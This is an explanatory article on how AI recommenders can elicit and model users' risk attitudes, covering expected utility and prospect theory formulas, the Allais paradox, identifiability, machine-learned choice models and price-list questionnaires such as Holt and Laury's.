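# Eliciting User Risk Attitudes for AI Systems That Make Recommendations Under Uncertainty

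## What a risk attitude is and why a recommender needs it

Software now recommends flights, driving routes, restaurants and investment portfolios. Almost all of these recommendations have uncertain outcomes, because flights run late, restaurants fill up and share prices fall. A person's risk attitude is how much expected gain they will give up to avoid uncertainty or to take it on. Economists and psychologists have developed ways to elicit risk attitudes from people's answers or behavior, and AI researchers now look to those methods when trying to fit a system to its user. Knowing the user's risk attitude matters more for AI agents, which book or buy on a person's behalf with little supervision, because the user may never see the options the agent turned down.

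Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate the problem with the example of Nate and Kate, who each want to eat out. Restaurant A is new, fashionable and takes no reservations, while Restaurant B is mediocre but certain to have a table. Both value dinner at A more than twice as much as dinner at B and think they have about a 50% chance of getting into A. Nate tries A, while Kate books B.

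Suppose a dinner at A is worth 10 to each of them, a dinner at B 4, and a wasted evening 0. Trying A is then worth 5 on average (10 × 0.5), against a certain 4 for B. An assistant that multiplied value by probability and picked the larger result would send both of them to A. Kate would have reason to complain, because she gives the bad outcome more weight than Nate does. She made no mistake about the food or the odds, and a developer could not learn how she weighs bad outcomes from a list of her favourite restaurants, however long.

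Recommending an investment portfolio raises the same difficulty with more at stake. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a comparison of model portfolios from 1970 to 2014 by the brokerage Charles Schwab. In the conservative portfolio, $10,000 grew to $389,519, with a maximum loss of 14%. In the aggressive one, it grew to $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Which portfolio is the better recommendation depends on the investor's attitude to risk.

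If a developer doesn't ask users about their risk attitudes, the system falls back on its default. For recommenders that run on language models, that default would mostly suit users whose risk attitudes are near the average, and would fit very cautious or very aggressive users poorly. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models with human participants and found the models in a narrow band near the human average, while the people ranged from extreme caution to high aggressiveness.

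### The basic terms, on one coin toss

A gamble, or lottery, is an option whose possible outcomes and probabilities a person can list in full. The term is technical, so a train journey with known odds of delay counts as a gamble. A fair coin that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of £50, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

Kate's certainty equivalent is the sure amount she would find exactly as good as the toss. If this is £40, she would give up £10 of the toss's £50 expected value to avoid the uncertainty. This £10, the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, is her risk premium. Kate is risk averse, meaning she prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value. If Nate's certainty equivalent is £50, his risk premium is zero and he is risk neutral. A friend whose certainty equivalent is £60 is risk seeking, with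 a risk premium of minus £10, and would turn down a sure £55 to keep the toss.

Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a particular person, as distinct from its price. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Collins's *expected utility theory* states that the utility of the certainty equivalent, the sure amount, equals the expected utility of the gamble. If Kate's utility is 0 for £0 and 1 for £100, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5, so her £40 must also have a utility of 0.5. The first £40 therefore adds as much utility for her as the next £60 would. Expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, represents all risk aversion this way, with each extra pound adding less utility than the one before, and the usual formulas reduce it to a single risk-aversion parameter.

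### Does caution belong inside the utilities?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates an awkward consequence of that account with two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys each of several cups equally, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very valuable upside. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. Expected utility theory gives them the same utility function, although they value coffee quite differently. Stefánsson makes the same point with money in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Two people both insist that the step from £0 to £50 matters exactly as much to them as the step from £50 to £100. One eagerly accepts an even chance of winning or losing £100, and the other refuses it. Their only explanation is that one enjoys gambling and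 the other detests it.

One could object that Nate and Kate never valued the restaurants alike. Kate dislikes risk, so trying for A is worth less to her, and her utilities should include that. Many economists have added that it doesn't matter whether caution is counted separately, because utilities are only a device for representing and predicting choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues answer with a third diner, Tate, who is risk neutral but dislikes the food at A. Kate and Tate both end up at B, and if Kate's caution is included in her utilities, the two can look identical.

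The economists' reply holds for a recommender that only has to predict choices among the same options in the same circumstances, but not when circumstances change. If Restaurant A starts taking reservations, Kate will want to go and Tate will not, but a system that stored one blended number for each of them would treat them alike.

Cautious people also differ in what they are cautious about. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three bets, each with an expected utility of 4.5. The payoffs are in utility itself, so the shrinking value of money cannot explain a preference among them. The first is a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third is a draw from a million balls, one of which wins about 5.5 million while each of the others loses 1. A person who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome will reject the second bet but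 may accept the third. A person who disregards very small probabilities will see the third as a certain loss of 1. Clatterbuck and colleagues focus on the wish to avoid the worst outcome, partly because experimenters have studied that kind of caution most.

### Three things that look like a risk attitude

A risk attitude is most easily confused with beliefs about the odds. If Kate had thought her chance of a table at A was 20%, trying A would be worth 2 on average on the numbers above, and she would book B even if she were not averse to risk. A system with only her booking to go on cannot distinguish risk aversion from a low estimate of the odds. The right response depends on which it is. A traveller who refuses short connections needs better information if she does so because she overestimates how often people miss them, and a longer layover if she knows the odds and still refuses.

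Risk capacity is how much loss a person can afford, as distinct from how much she is willing to risk. It depends on her income and assets, which questions about gambles won't reveal. A pensioner who lives off her savings may enjoy a gamble she can't afford to lose. British regulators have long asked financial advisers to establish both capacity and willingness. The Financial Services Authority's *Assessing suitability* (2011) defines capacity for loss as the customer's ability to absorb falls in the value of an investment, and reports that most advisers considered attitude to risk while many neglected capacity. Of 366 client files that the regulator had failed as unsuitable, 199 failed because the investments did not match the customer's attitude to risk. The regulator warned that these files, some of them from higher-risk firms, did not represent the whole market. *Suitability (MiFID and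 insurance-based investment products provisions)* (2019), part of the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority, which succeeded the Financial Services Authority, requires firms to ask about ability to bear losses as part of the client's financial situation, and about risk tolerance as part of the client's objectives.

The last preference that can be mistaken for a risk attitude is a dislike of unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic demonstration, an urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is, as if they thought there were fewer than 30 black balls. Most would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if there are more than 30 black balls. No estimate of the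 number of black balls fits both choices, but in each case people choose the bet whose odds they know.

Economists following Frank Knight use "risk" for choices with known probabilities, such as roulette, and "uncertainty" for choices with unknown probabilities, such as a bet on a football match. Most recommendations fall between the two. Stefánsson argues that with good enough statistics it is reasonable to act as if one knew the odds. An airline with ten years of punctuality records comes close to that standard, but a new airline has no such records. A traveller who avoids the new airline may still be willing to accept a one-in-five chance of delay if she knows those are the odds.

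### What counts as evidence

We can learn about a person's risk attitude from her stated preferences, which are what she says she wants or would choose, and from her revealed preferences, which are what her actual choices imply she wants. Some economists defined preference as nothing more than a tendency to choose. Stated and revealed preferences can differ even when the person is honest. A man may describe himself as a careful traveller but always reach the airport only fifty minutes before departure. Clatterbuck and colleagues add a third kind, deep preferences, which would best satisfy a person's underlying values, but set them aside as the hardest to elicit.

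Neither stated preferences nor past choices are the natural default evidence for an AI system. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent that chose between lotteries using participants' written instructions with one that had only their past choices. The experiment was motivated by the concern that people "cannot fully articulate their preferences", so an agent can follow its instructions faithfully and still choose wrongly. A person who could describe her preferences exactly might do better to write them down.

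Any way of collecting such evidence should be reliable and valid. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated on the same person. Validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose an investment questionnaire asks clients how they feel about shares. If a client scores 3 out of 10 in March and 8 in June, though nothing in her life has changed, the questionnaire is unreliable. If she scores 3 every time because she expects a crash, it is reliable but not valid, since it has measured her forecast rather than her attitude to risk.

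### From evidence to recommendation

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three steps for fitting a system to a user: collect behaviour or judgements about uncertain options, fit a model of the attitude behind them, and use the model to choose actions that the user will approve of. One of their travel examples can illustrate all three. An assistant offers two itineraries. The steady one takes 14 hours with probability 0.4 and 16 hours with probability 0.6. The other takes 8 hours with probability 0.4 and 20 hours with probability 0.6. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who picks the steady one is avoiding uncertainty about her travel time, if nothing else separates the two. The assistant fits a model to her choice, which might be a label such as "cautious" or a number on a continuous scale. It then uses the model to rank next month's flights.

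A single answer shows little about how strongly the traveller prefers the steady itinerary. She might accept an average trip ten minutes longer to get it, or two hours longer, and give the same answer. The paper attributes most of the obstacles to people's answers, which are noisy and shift with context, and suggests that better learning algorithms probably will not remove them.

The steps also constrain each other, because different learning processes take different kinds of data. The authors pair them as follows.

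Imitation learning trains a system on records of people's observed behaviour so that it reproduces what succeeded. A variant, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that best explain the records and applies them to situations the records do not contain.

Self-reported risk attitudes suit prompting, in which the user or developer tells a language model in ordinary words how to behave, for instance to make a reservation "and be risk averse". The model adjusts its output without needing a set of training examples for each user.

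In preference modelling, the user rates or compares options, and a preference model learns to predict which ones she will prefer. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the system to produce options that the preference model scores highly.

The pairing of methods with types of data is loose, since a rating is itself a piece of behaviour and anyone can paste a list of past bookings into a prompt. Clatterbuck and colleagues still use it to choose between methods based on the quality of their data. They judge actual behaviour more valid than hypothetical choices, and general self-reports more reliable than choices between lotteries, so they lean towards imitation learning and prompting and away from preference modelling. But validity and reliability are different standards, and data can meet one without the other. A record of real bookings can be valid but too sparse or erratic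 to give consistent results, and a self-report can be reliable but inaccurate if a person gives the same flattering account of herself every year.

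## Writing a risk attitude as numbers

Kate's certainty equivalent of £40, for a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing, covers only one gamble. Before an assistant can use it to rank flights or portfolios, a developer has to pick a formula that uses her answer to price gambles she has never considered. Economists, psychologists and financial mathematicians have proposed several. The choice can change the recommendation, because two formulas can give the same price for one gamble and very different prices for another. The easiest way to compare the formulas is to price the same gamble with each, here a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, which has an expected value of $50.

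### Caution as the shrinking value of money

In expected utility theory, the most common utility function is u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), where x is an amount of money and γ is the risk-aversion parameter. The formula is undefined at γ = 1, so economists use the logarithm of x there. When γ is 0, utility equals the amount of money and the person is risk neutral. When γ is 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of the amount. Ignoring the constant factor, $100 has a utility of 10, so a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 5, the same as a certain $25. The certainty equivalent is therefore $25. The risk premium is also $25, because the gamble's expected value is $50. Kate's £40 corresponds to a γ of about 0.24.

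Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because the person gives up the same fraction of a gamble's value at every scale. If the prize is $1,000 instead of $100, the certainty equivalent is $250 instead of $25.

The same γ can imply very different levels of caution depending on whether outcomes include what the person already owns. The calculation above leaves existing wealth out. If she has $10,000 in savings and the developer adds it to each outcome before taking square roots, the gamble is worth $49.94 to her, which makes her almost risk-neutral. A γ borrowed from a published study is therefore of little use unless the developer knows whether the researchers counted wealth. Clatterbuck and colleagues report evidence that most people evaluate changes in their wealth rather than the total they end up with. But if wealth is left out and γ is 1 or more, $0 has a utility of minus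 infinity, so the formula assigns no value to any gamble that might pay nothing.

The main alternative is constant absolute risk aversion, with u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax). A person's dollar premium for a given gamble stays the same however much she already has, so adding $50 to every outcome raises her certainty equivalent by exactly $50. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026) traces the link between constant absolute risk aversion and exponential utility to the economist John Pratt, who measured risk aversion by how sharply the utility curve bends relative to its slope. If that measure is the same positive number at every amount, utility must be exponential.

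Under constant absolute risk aversion, setting a to about 0.0244 gives the standard gamble a certainty equivalent of $25. Constant relative risk aversion can fit that answer equally well, but the two formulas diverge when the prize rises to $1,000. The certainty equivalent is then only about $28 under constant absolute risk aversion, compared with $250 under constant relative risk aversion. The value of a also depends on the currency, so a developer who switches from dollars to yen has to convert a but not γ.

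Pratt's measure also leads to the formula investment advisers will know best. For small gambles, the risk premium is roughly half the absolute risk aversion times the variance, which is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. Mean-variance preferences apply that rule to gambles of any size: value = mean − (k/2) × variance. The standard gamble has a variance of 2,500, so with k at 0.02 it is worth $50 − $25 = $25. The formula is convenient for portfolios because it needs only two numbers for each one, the mean and the variance.

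However, the formula penalises good surprises as heavily as bad ones. A 50% chance of $300 has a mean of $150 and a variance of 22,500, which gives a value of minus $75. Anyone who followed the formula would pay up to $75 to get rid of a free chance to win $300. The formula is safer for small risks with roughly symmetrical outcomes.

### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais devised a problem in 1953 in which a person makes two choices. The first is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that most people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

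No utility function allows both choices. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing the certain $1 million means that u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). Choosing the 10% chance of $5 million means that 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives the reverse, 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

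People seem to dislike an extra 1% chance of getting nothing much more when it spoils a certainty than when they will probably get nothing anyway. A traveller might likewise pay a good deal to raise her chance of making a connection from 99% to 100%, but very little to raise it from 50% to 51%. Expected utility theory values both improvements equally. A defender of the theory can reply that the majority are making a mistake, but a system that has to predict its user's choices still needs a formula that allows for this pattern.

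### Caution as a weight on probabilities

Rank-dependent theories keep the utilities and change how much each probability counts. The philosopher Lara Buchak's version, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome, since the person is certain to do at least that well. It then adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a function r of the chance of getting at least that far:

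REU = u(x₁) + r(chance of at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(chance of at least x₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

with the outcomes ranked from worst to best. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², possible improvements count for less and the person is cautious. With utility equal to money, the standard gamble is then worth $0 plus 0.5² × $100, which is $25 again.

Rank-dependent utility can accommodate the Allais choices. Suppose utility is the square root of money in millions, and the probability of getting at least each amount is squared. The certain $1 million is then worth 1, and the alternative (a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing) is worth about 0.99. In the second pair, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.012 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.022. Most people choose the higher-valued option in both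 pairs.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe an alternative, weighted-linear utility, which discounts outcomes by their size instead of their rank. With their example weight, 1/(1 + ⁴√x), the standard gamble is worth $19.37. A 50% chance of $1 is worth 33 cents, a larger fraction of the prize, so the person is less risk-averse when the stakes are small.

Financial mathematicians usually start from losses. Conditional value-at-risk is the average of the worst outcomes that make up a chosen share η of the probability. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, write it for a random loss Z as the minimum, over all thresholds r, of r + E[(Z − r)₊]/η. The subscript plus means that only losses beyond r count, and the minimizing r is the loss at which the worst share begins. The standard gamble is equivalent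 to six equally likely outcomes, three of $0 and three of $100. If η is two-thirds, the worst outcomes are $0, $0, $0 and $100, so the gamble is worth their average, $25. If η is a half or less, the worst outcomes are all $0, so the gamble is worth nothing.

Spectral risk measures generalise this to a weighted average of all the outcomes, in which a worse outcome never gets less weight than a better one. For example, giving half the weight to the overall mean ($50) and half to the mean of the worst 50% of outcomes ($0) produces $25 again. Squaring the probabilities is also a spectral measure when utility is money, with weights that fall steadily from 2 at the worst end to 0 at the best.

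### Prospect theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman set out to describe how people make choices, without claiming that those choices are rational. Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of their theory, departs from expected utility in three ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and distort probabilities.

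*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) gives the value of a gamble with two possible gains as w(p)v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))v(z₂), where z₁ is the larger gain, p its probability, v a value function and w a weighting function. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for a typical participant were v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses. Their weighting function for gains was w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61), with 0.69 in place of 0.61 for losses. In the standard gamble, the 0.5 probability gets a weight of 0.42 and the $100 has a value of 57.5, so the gamble has a value of 24.2, the same as a sure gain of about $37.

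The same numbers describe a person who is cautious in some situations and risk-seeking in others. She would value a 1% chance of $100 at $3.72, more than its expected value of $1, and would pay $2.55 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $100. She would accept a coin toss that might lose her $100 only if the prize were at least about $274. A single γ does not easily describe people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance, as many do.

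The reference point is awkward for a recommender because the recommender's own wording can move it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about an epidemic expected to kill 600 people. When the options were worded as lives saved, 72% of participants chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were worded as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. A travel assistant could similarly get different answers about the same ticket by describing the fare as "$50 off" or as "$50 more than last week."

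The formula can be right even when the 1992 numbers are wrong for a particular choice. In the first Allais pair, the formula with those numbers ranks the gamble with the chance of $5 million higher, but most people choose the other option.

### When two formulas give the same answer

The table prices three gambles with each formula. The five cautious rows between expected value and prospect theory all use parameters chosen to give $25 for the standard gamble.

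| Formula and setting | 50% chance of $100 | 50/50 between $100 and $50 | 10% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $50.00 | $75.00 | $10.00 |
| Square-root utility (γ = 0.5) | $25.00 | $72.86 | $1.00 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion (a ≈ 0.0244) | $25.00 | $67.81 | $3.93 |
| Mean-variance (k = 0.02) | $25.00 | $68.75 | $1.00 |
| Linear utility, squared probabilities | $25.00 | $62.50 | $1.00 |
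| Conditional value-at-risk, worst two-thirds | $25.00 | $62.50 | $0.00 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, 1992 estimates | $37.38 | $70.53 | $14.82 |

If a user says that the standard gamble is worth $25 to her, the developer can't tell from that answer which cautious row describes her. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the available data can single out one set of parameter values or, in this case, one formula.

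More questions help only if they are the right kind. With square-root utility, a chance p of winning a prize X, and otherwise nothing, is worth (p√X)². This equals p²X, its value with squared probabilities, so a questionnaire could include a thousand such gambles without distinguishing the two. The values differ only when the worse outcome is more than nothing. For example, a coin toss between $100 and $50 is worth $72.86 with square-root utility and $62.50 with squared probabilities.

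The gap can change what an adviser should recommend. Suppose an investment will pay either $20,000 or $10,000 with equal probability, and the alternative is a guaranteed $13,500. The investment is worth $14,571 to a user with square-root utility, so the adviser should recommend it, but only $12,500 to a user who squares probabilities, who should be advised to take the guarantee.

Telling other pairs of rules apart takes different questions. For example, one rule squares the probability of the better outcome, and another averages the worst two-thirds of outcomes. Both give the better outcome of a coin toss a weight of a quarter, so they value every coin toss the same. But they value an 80% chance of $100 differently, the first at $64 and the second at $70.

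Cheng and colleagues prove a more general result for spectral risk measures. Under some technical conditions, any two attitudes on a finite list of candidates lead to different best choices in at least one situation, so suitable questions can narrow the list. The result assumes that the person's true attitude is on the list and that she always makes the best choice according to that attitude.

Real people are less consistent, and models of choice usually include a parameter for that. In a common rule, the probability of choosing option A is proportional to e^(ηV(A)), where V(A) is the option's value and η here measures how consistently the person picks the better option. For example, a person with square-root utility who chooses between the standard gamble and a sure $20 takes the gamble 63% of the time if η is 1 and 99% of the time if η is 10. A developer who sees her take it 63% of the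 time cannot tell whether she barely prefers it or clearly prefers it but often picks the option she likes less.

### Fixing a theory or learning a function

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers against choosing one of these formulas in advance and estimating its parameters for each user. Some experiments support cumulative prospect theory, some support rank-dependent theories, and others cast doubt on rank-dependent theories. Experimenters who allow for differences between participants keep finding them, even within one task, and the same person may fit different theories in different contexts. Prospect theory also has more adjustable parameters than expected utility, which lets it fit the data better even if it is no closer to the truth. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect machine learning that estimates a user's preferences directly from data to do better than any existing theory.

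The largest test of that idea in risky choice uses choices13k, a set of about 13,000 pairs of gambles put to online workers. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, trained neural networks on the 9,831 pairs with known odds and tested them on pairs left out of training. They scored each network by how often it picked the gamble that most people chose. A network restricted to expected utility, but able to learn any utility function, scored 81.41%. One that could also learn a probability weighting function, as in prospect theory, scored 82.33%. An unconstrained network that took both gambles as input at once scored 84.81%. Its advantage came largely from context, since how much people valued a gamble depended on what the other gamble offered, which none of the formulas above allows for.

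The gains are modest, though, and Hong and colleagues show that simple formulas can achieve most of the accuracy. Using an automated search for short formulas on the same data, they reached 77.2% with plain expected value, 81.3% with a power utility function and 82.4% with an eight-constant form of prospect theory, which matches the accuracy of the neural version.

Recent models learn from more than gambles. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised models, including one based on prospect theory, in all but one experiment. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports average prediction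 errors on choices13k of 0.43 for Centaur, 0.66 for the published cognitive model and 0.69 for guessing. This means Centaur gave roughly 65% probability to the option a person went on to choose, and the cognitive model gave it roughly 52%. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, scored 0.44.

The comparison overstates Centaur's advantage over theory, because Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could use a participant's earlier answers to predict the next. In choices13k, people answered each question five times, so some of Centaur's advantage probably comes from seeing their previous answers to the same question. Earlier answers cannot explain the whole advantage across experiments, though. In 27 other tasks, Oh and Gobet hid the content of the questions and the feedback but left the earlier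 choices visible, and their models did worse than chance.

Their models also generalized poorly. On eighteen experiments unlike the training data, only three of the fourteen beat an ordinary language model without the extra training. Results from laboratory gambles may therefore not apply to decisions such as booking flights.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people decide. This is acceptable in a recommender that needs only predictions, but it is a bigger drawback when the user wants to inspect or correct the attitude that the system has attributed to her. She can dispute "you would give up $25 to avoid this toss" much more easily than the weights of a network. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) tries to address this with a language model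 that writes out its reasoning before it predicts a choice. The model came to rely on a long list of overlapping reasons, including "anchoring bias" and "near miss effect" as well as "risk-seeking", and these do not give a developer a number to apply to a new decision.

The strongest argument for a fixed formula is how little data one user supplies. According to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024), choices13k pooled data from 14,711 workers, each of whom saw 20 pairs of gambles. The small network trained in that paper has 2,273 parameters. Twenty answers from a single user are far too few to estimate those parameters, but plenty for a rough estimate of γ. Peterson and colleagues found the same pattern across people. With as little data as earlier experiments had, cumulative prospect theory beat their more flexible version of prospect theory, and their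 unconstrained network was prone to fitting noise.

Simple formulas can also be very accurate on simple gambles. Economists measure this by completeness, which is how much of the possible improvement over a naive guess a theory achieves. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) reports a completeness of 0.972 for fitted cumulative prospect theory in predicting certainty equivalents. Completeness falls to 0.641 with parameters from earlier studies, and with random parameters the theory does worse than guessing the midpoint of each gamble. A developer who copies parameters from earlier studies therefore loses about a third of the fitted theory's improvement over a naive guess.

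A theory could score high only because it is flexible enough to fit anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) raised this worry about a three-parameter version of cumulative prospect theory that was 95% complete on 25 gambles. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) tested for this by fitting both theories and AI systems to simulated data and measuring how much each failed to fit. A two-parameter version predicted real certainty equivalents nearly as well as language models did, and it ruled out many more patterns that people might have shown but didn't. That is a good reason to start with the two parameters when a recommender has few answers per user. However, these studies mostly use simple two-outcome gambles and predict typical answers, not one person's. The theories fall further behind on the much more varied gambles in choices13k.

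The two approaches can be combined. Peterson and colleagues trained a network that switches between two utility functions and two weighting functions depending on the gambles. It scored 84.15%, close to the unconstrained network, with less data. They then adjusted the version fitted to everyone to each participant. Its average squared error on individual choices was 0.058, against 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory. *Learning Personalized Risk Preferences for Recommendation* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the prospect-theory formula but fits a separate value function to each customer of a shopping recommender, treating the spread of a product's star ratings as a gamble. The recommender outperformed standard ones on several e-commerce datasets.

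Every method described so far takes a list of outcomes and their probabilities as input, but few real recommendations arrive in that form. In the main experiment by Hong and colleagues, 2,634 participants chose which of two customers to target with a promotion, knowing each customer's chance of buying before and after it. Half also saw the resulting odds of zero, one or two sales. Participants who didn't see the odds relied on the visible percentages, mainly the chance of a sale after the promotion, and a simple formula based on those percentages predicted their choices. Only participants who saw the odds behaved as if they were also evaluating a gamble, and they did not earn more on average. A traveller comparing two itineraries with three connections each is like the participants who didn't see the odds. If the assistant calculates her chance of arriving on time and shows it to her, she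 may choose differently, and the risk attitude fitted to her choices may also change.

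## Asking people to choose between gambles

To use a formula for risk attitudes, a recommender needs parameters that fit the user. The most direct way to find them is to offer her gambles with stated odds and see which she picks. Economists have several standard formats for this, which differ in how much effort they require from the user and how precisely they measure her risk attitude.

### The price list

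In a multiple price list, a person chooses one gamble from each pair in a list. One gamble is safer than the other, and the riskier one improves from row to row, so almost everyone eventually switches to it. The best-known list comes from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). Its safe gamble pays $2.00 or $1.60, and its risky gamble pays $3.85 or $0.10. Within a row, each gamble has the same chance of paying its higher prize. That chance starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points per row. After a participant completed the list, the experimenters drew one row at random and played the gamble she had chosen there for cash, so any of her choices could determine her payment.

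| Row | Chance of higher prize | Average of safe gamble | Average of risky gamble | γ at which the two are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
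| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | none |

A risk-neutral person considers only average payoffs, so she takes the safe gamble in the first four rows and the risky one from row 5 on. A cautious person switches later. Everyone should have switched by row 10, where the choice is between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85.

The last column comes from comparing the utility a person gains and loses by moving from the safe gamble to the risky one. She gains u(3.85) − u(2.00) if the higher prize comes up and loses u(1.60) − u(0.10) if it doesn't. The two gambles are equally good when the chance of the higher prize equals the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. With square-root utility (γ = 0.5), the gain is 1.962 − 1.414 = 0.548 and the loss is 1.265 − 0.316 = 0.949, so the break-even chance is 0.949/1.497, or 63%. A person with this utility function takes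 the safe gamble at 60% and the risky one at 70%, so she switches in row 7.

A developer needs to work backward from the row to γ. The break-even chance is 60% when γ is 0.41 and 70% when γ is 0.68, so anyone who first takes the risky gamble in row 7 has a γ between those two values. That range depends on the formula, because a person with linear utility (γ = 0) who squares probabilities has a break-even chance of 67% and also switches in row 7.

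About two-thirds of Holt and Laury's participants made more than four safe choices, even though no prize was above $4. The most common totals were four and five safe choices (26% of participants each), followed by six (23%).

### A price list for travellers

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a domain-specific assistant could ask about options from its domain. Their two itineraries can serve as one row of a list. The steady itinerary takes 14 or 16 hours and the variable one takes 8 or 20, each with a 40% chance of the shorter time. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who prefers the steady one dislikes variation in travel time.

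To find out how much she dislikes the spread in travel times, the assistant can vary the chance of the faster arrival, as Holt and Laury varied the chance of the higher prize. If that chance is p, the steady itinerary averages 16 − 2p hours and the variable one 20 − 12p. The averages are equal at 40%. The variable itinerary is one hour faster on average at 50%, two hours faster at 60% and three hours faster at 70%. A traveller who chooses the steady itinerary at 60% but the variable one at 70% will accept two extra hours on average to avoid the wider spread, but not three. The assistant can use that figure for similar trips without assuming any utility function.

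Even when the averages are equal, her choice may depend on something besides her attitude to risk. Suppose she has a meeting 18 hours after she sets off. The steady itinerary always gets her there in time, but the variable one does so only 40% of the time. If the meeting is 12 hours after she sets off, only the variable itinerary gives her any chance of making it. She might well reverse her choice without any change in her attitude to risk, so the assistant should ask about deadlines first. Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe the steady option as the one with a long layover, and some people hate airports. Describing both options only by their hours avoids this problem.

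### Shorter formats

A price list is a lot to take in at once. The simplest alternative is to show one pair of gambles at a time, in no particular order. This is easy to explain, but the developer can't read γ off a switching row and has to estimate it from all the answers together. Each choice puts a bound on γ. If a user with constant relative risk aversion prefers a 50% chance of $100 to a sure $20, her γ is below 0.57. If she then prefers a sure $30 to the same gamble, her γ is above 0.42. Many randomly drawn pairs are less informative than these two because earlier answers already imply the choice, so some systems use an algorithm to pick the next pair.

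With an ordered menu, each person makes only one choice. The economists Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman popularised a version that Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, also used. It offers five coin tosses, paying 16 or 16, 12 or 24, 8 or 32, 4 or 40, and 0 or 48 in an experimental currency. Each step down the menu adds 2 to the average and 6 to the standard deviation. A person who picks the second toss has a γ between 0.67 and 2. At the upper limit, γ = 2, utility is −1/x, and the person is indifferent between the first two tosses because −1/16 is halfway between −1/12 and −1/24.

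The last toss suits everyone with a γ below 0.20, so the menu can't separate slightly cautious people from risk seekers. Some versions add a sixth toss with a lower average payoff and a wider spread, which only a risk seeker would want. Savers have already used an ordered menu if their pension plan offers a conservative, a moderate and an aggressive portfolio.

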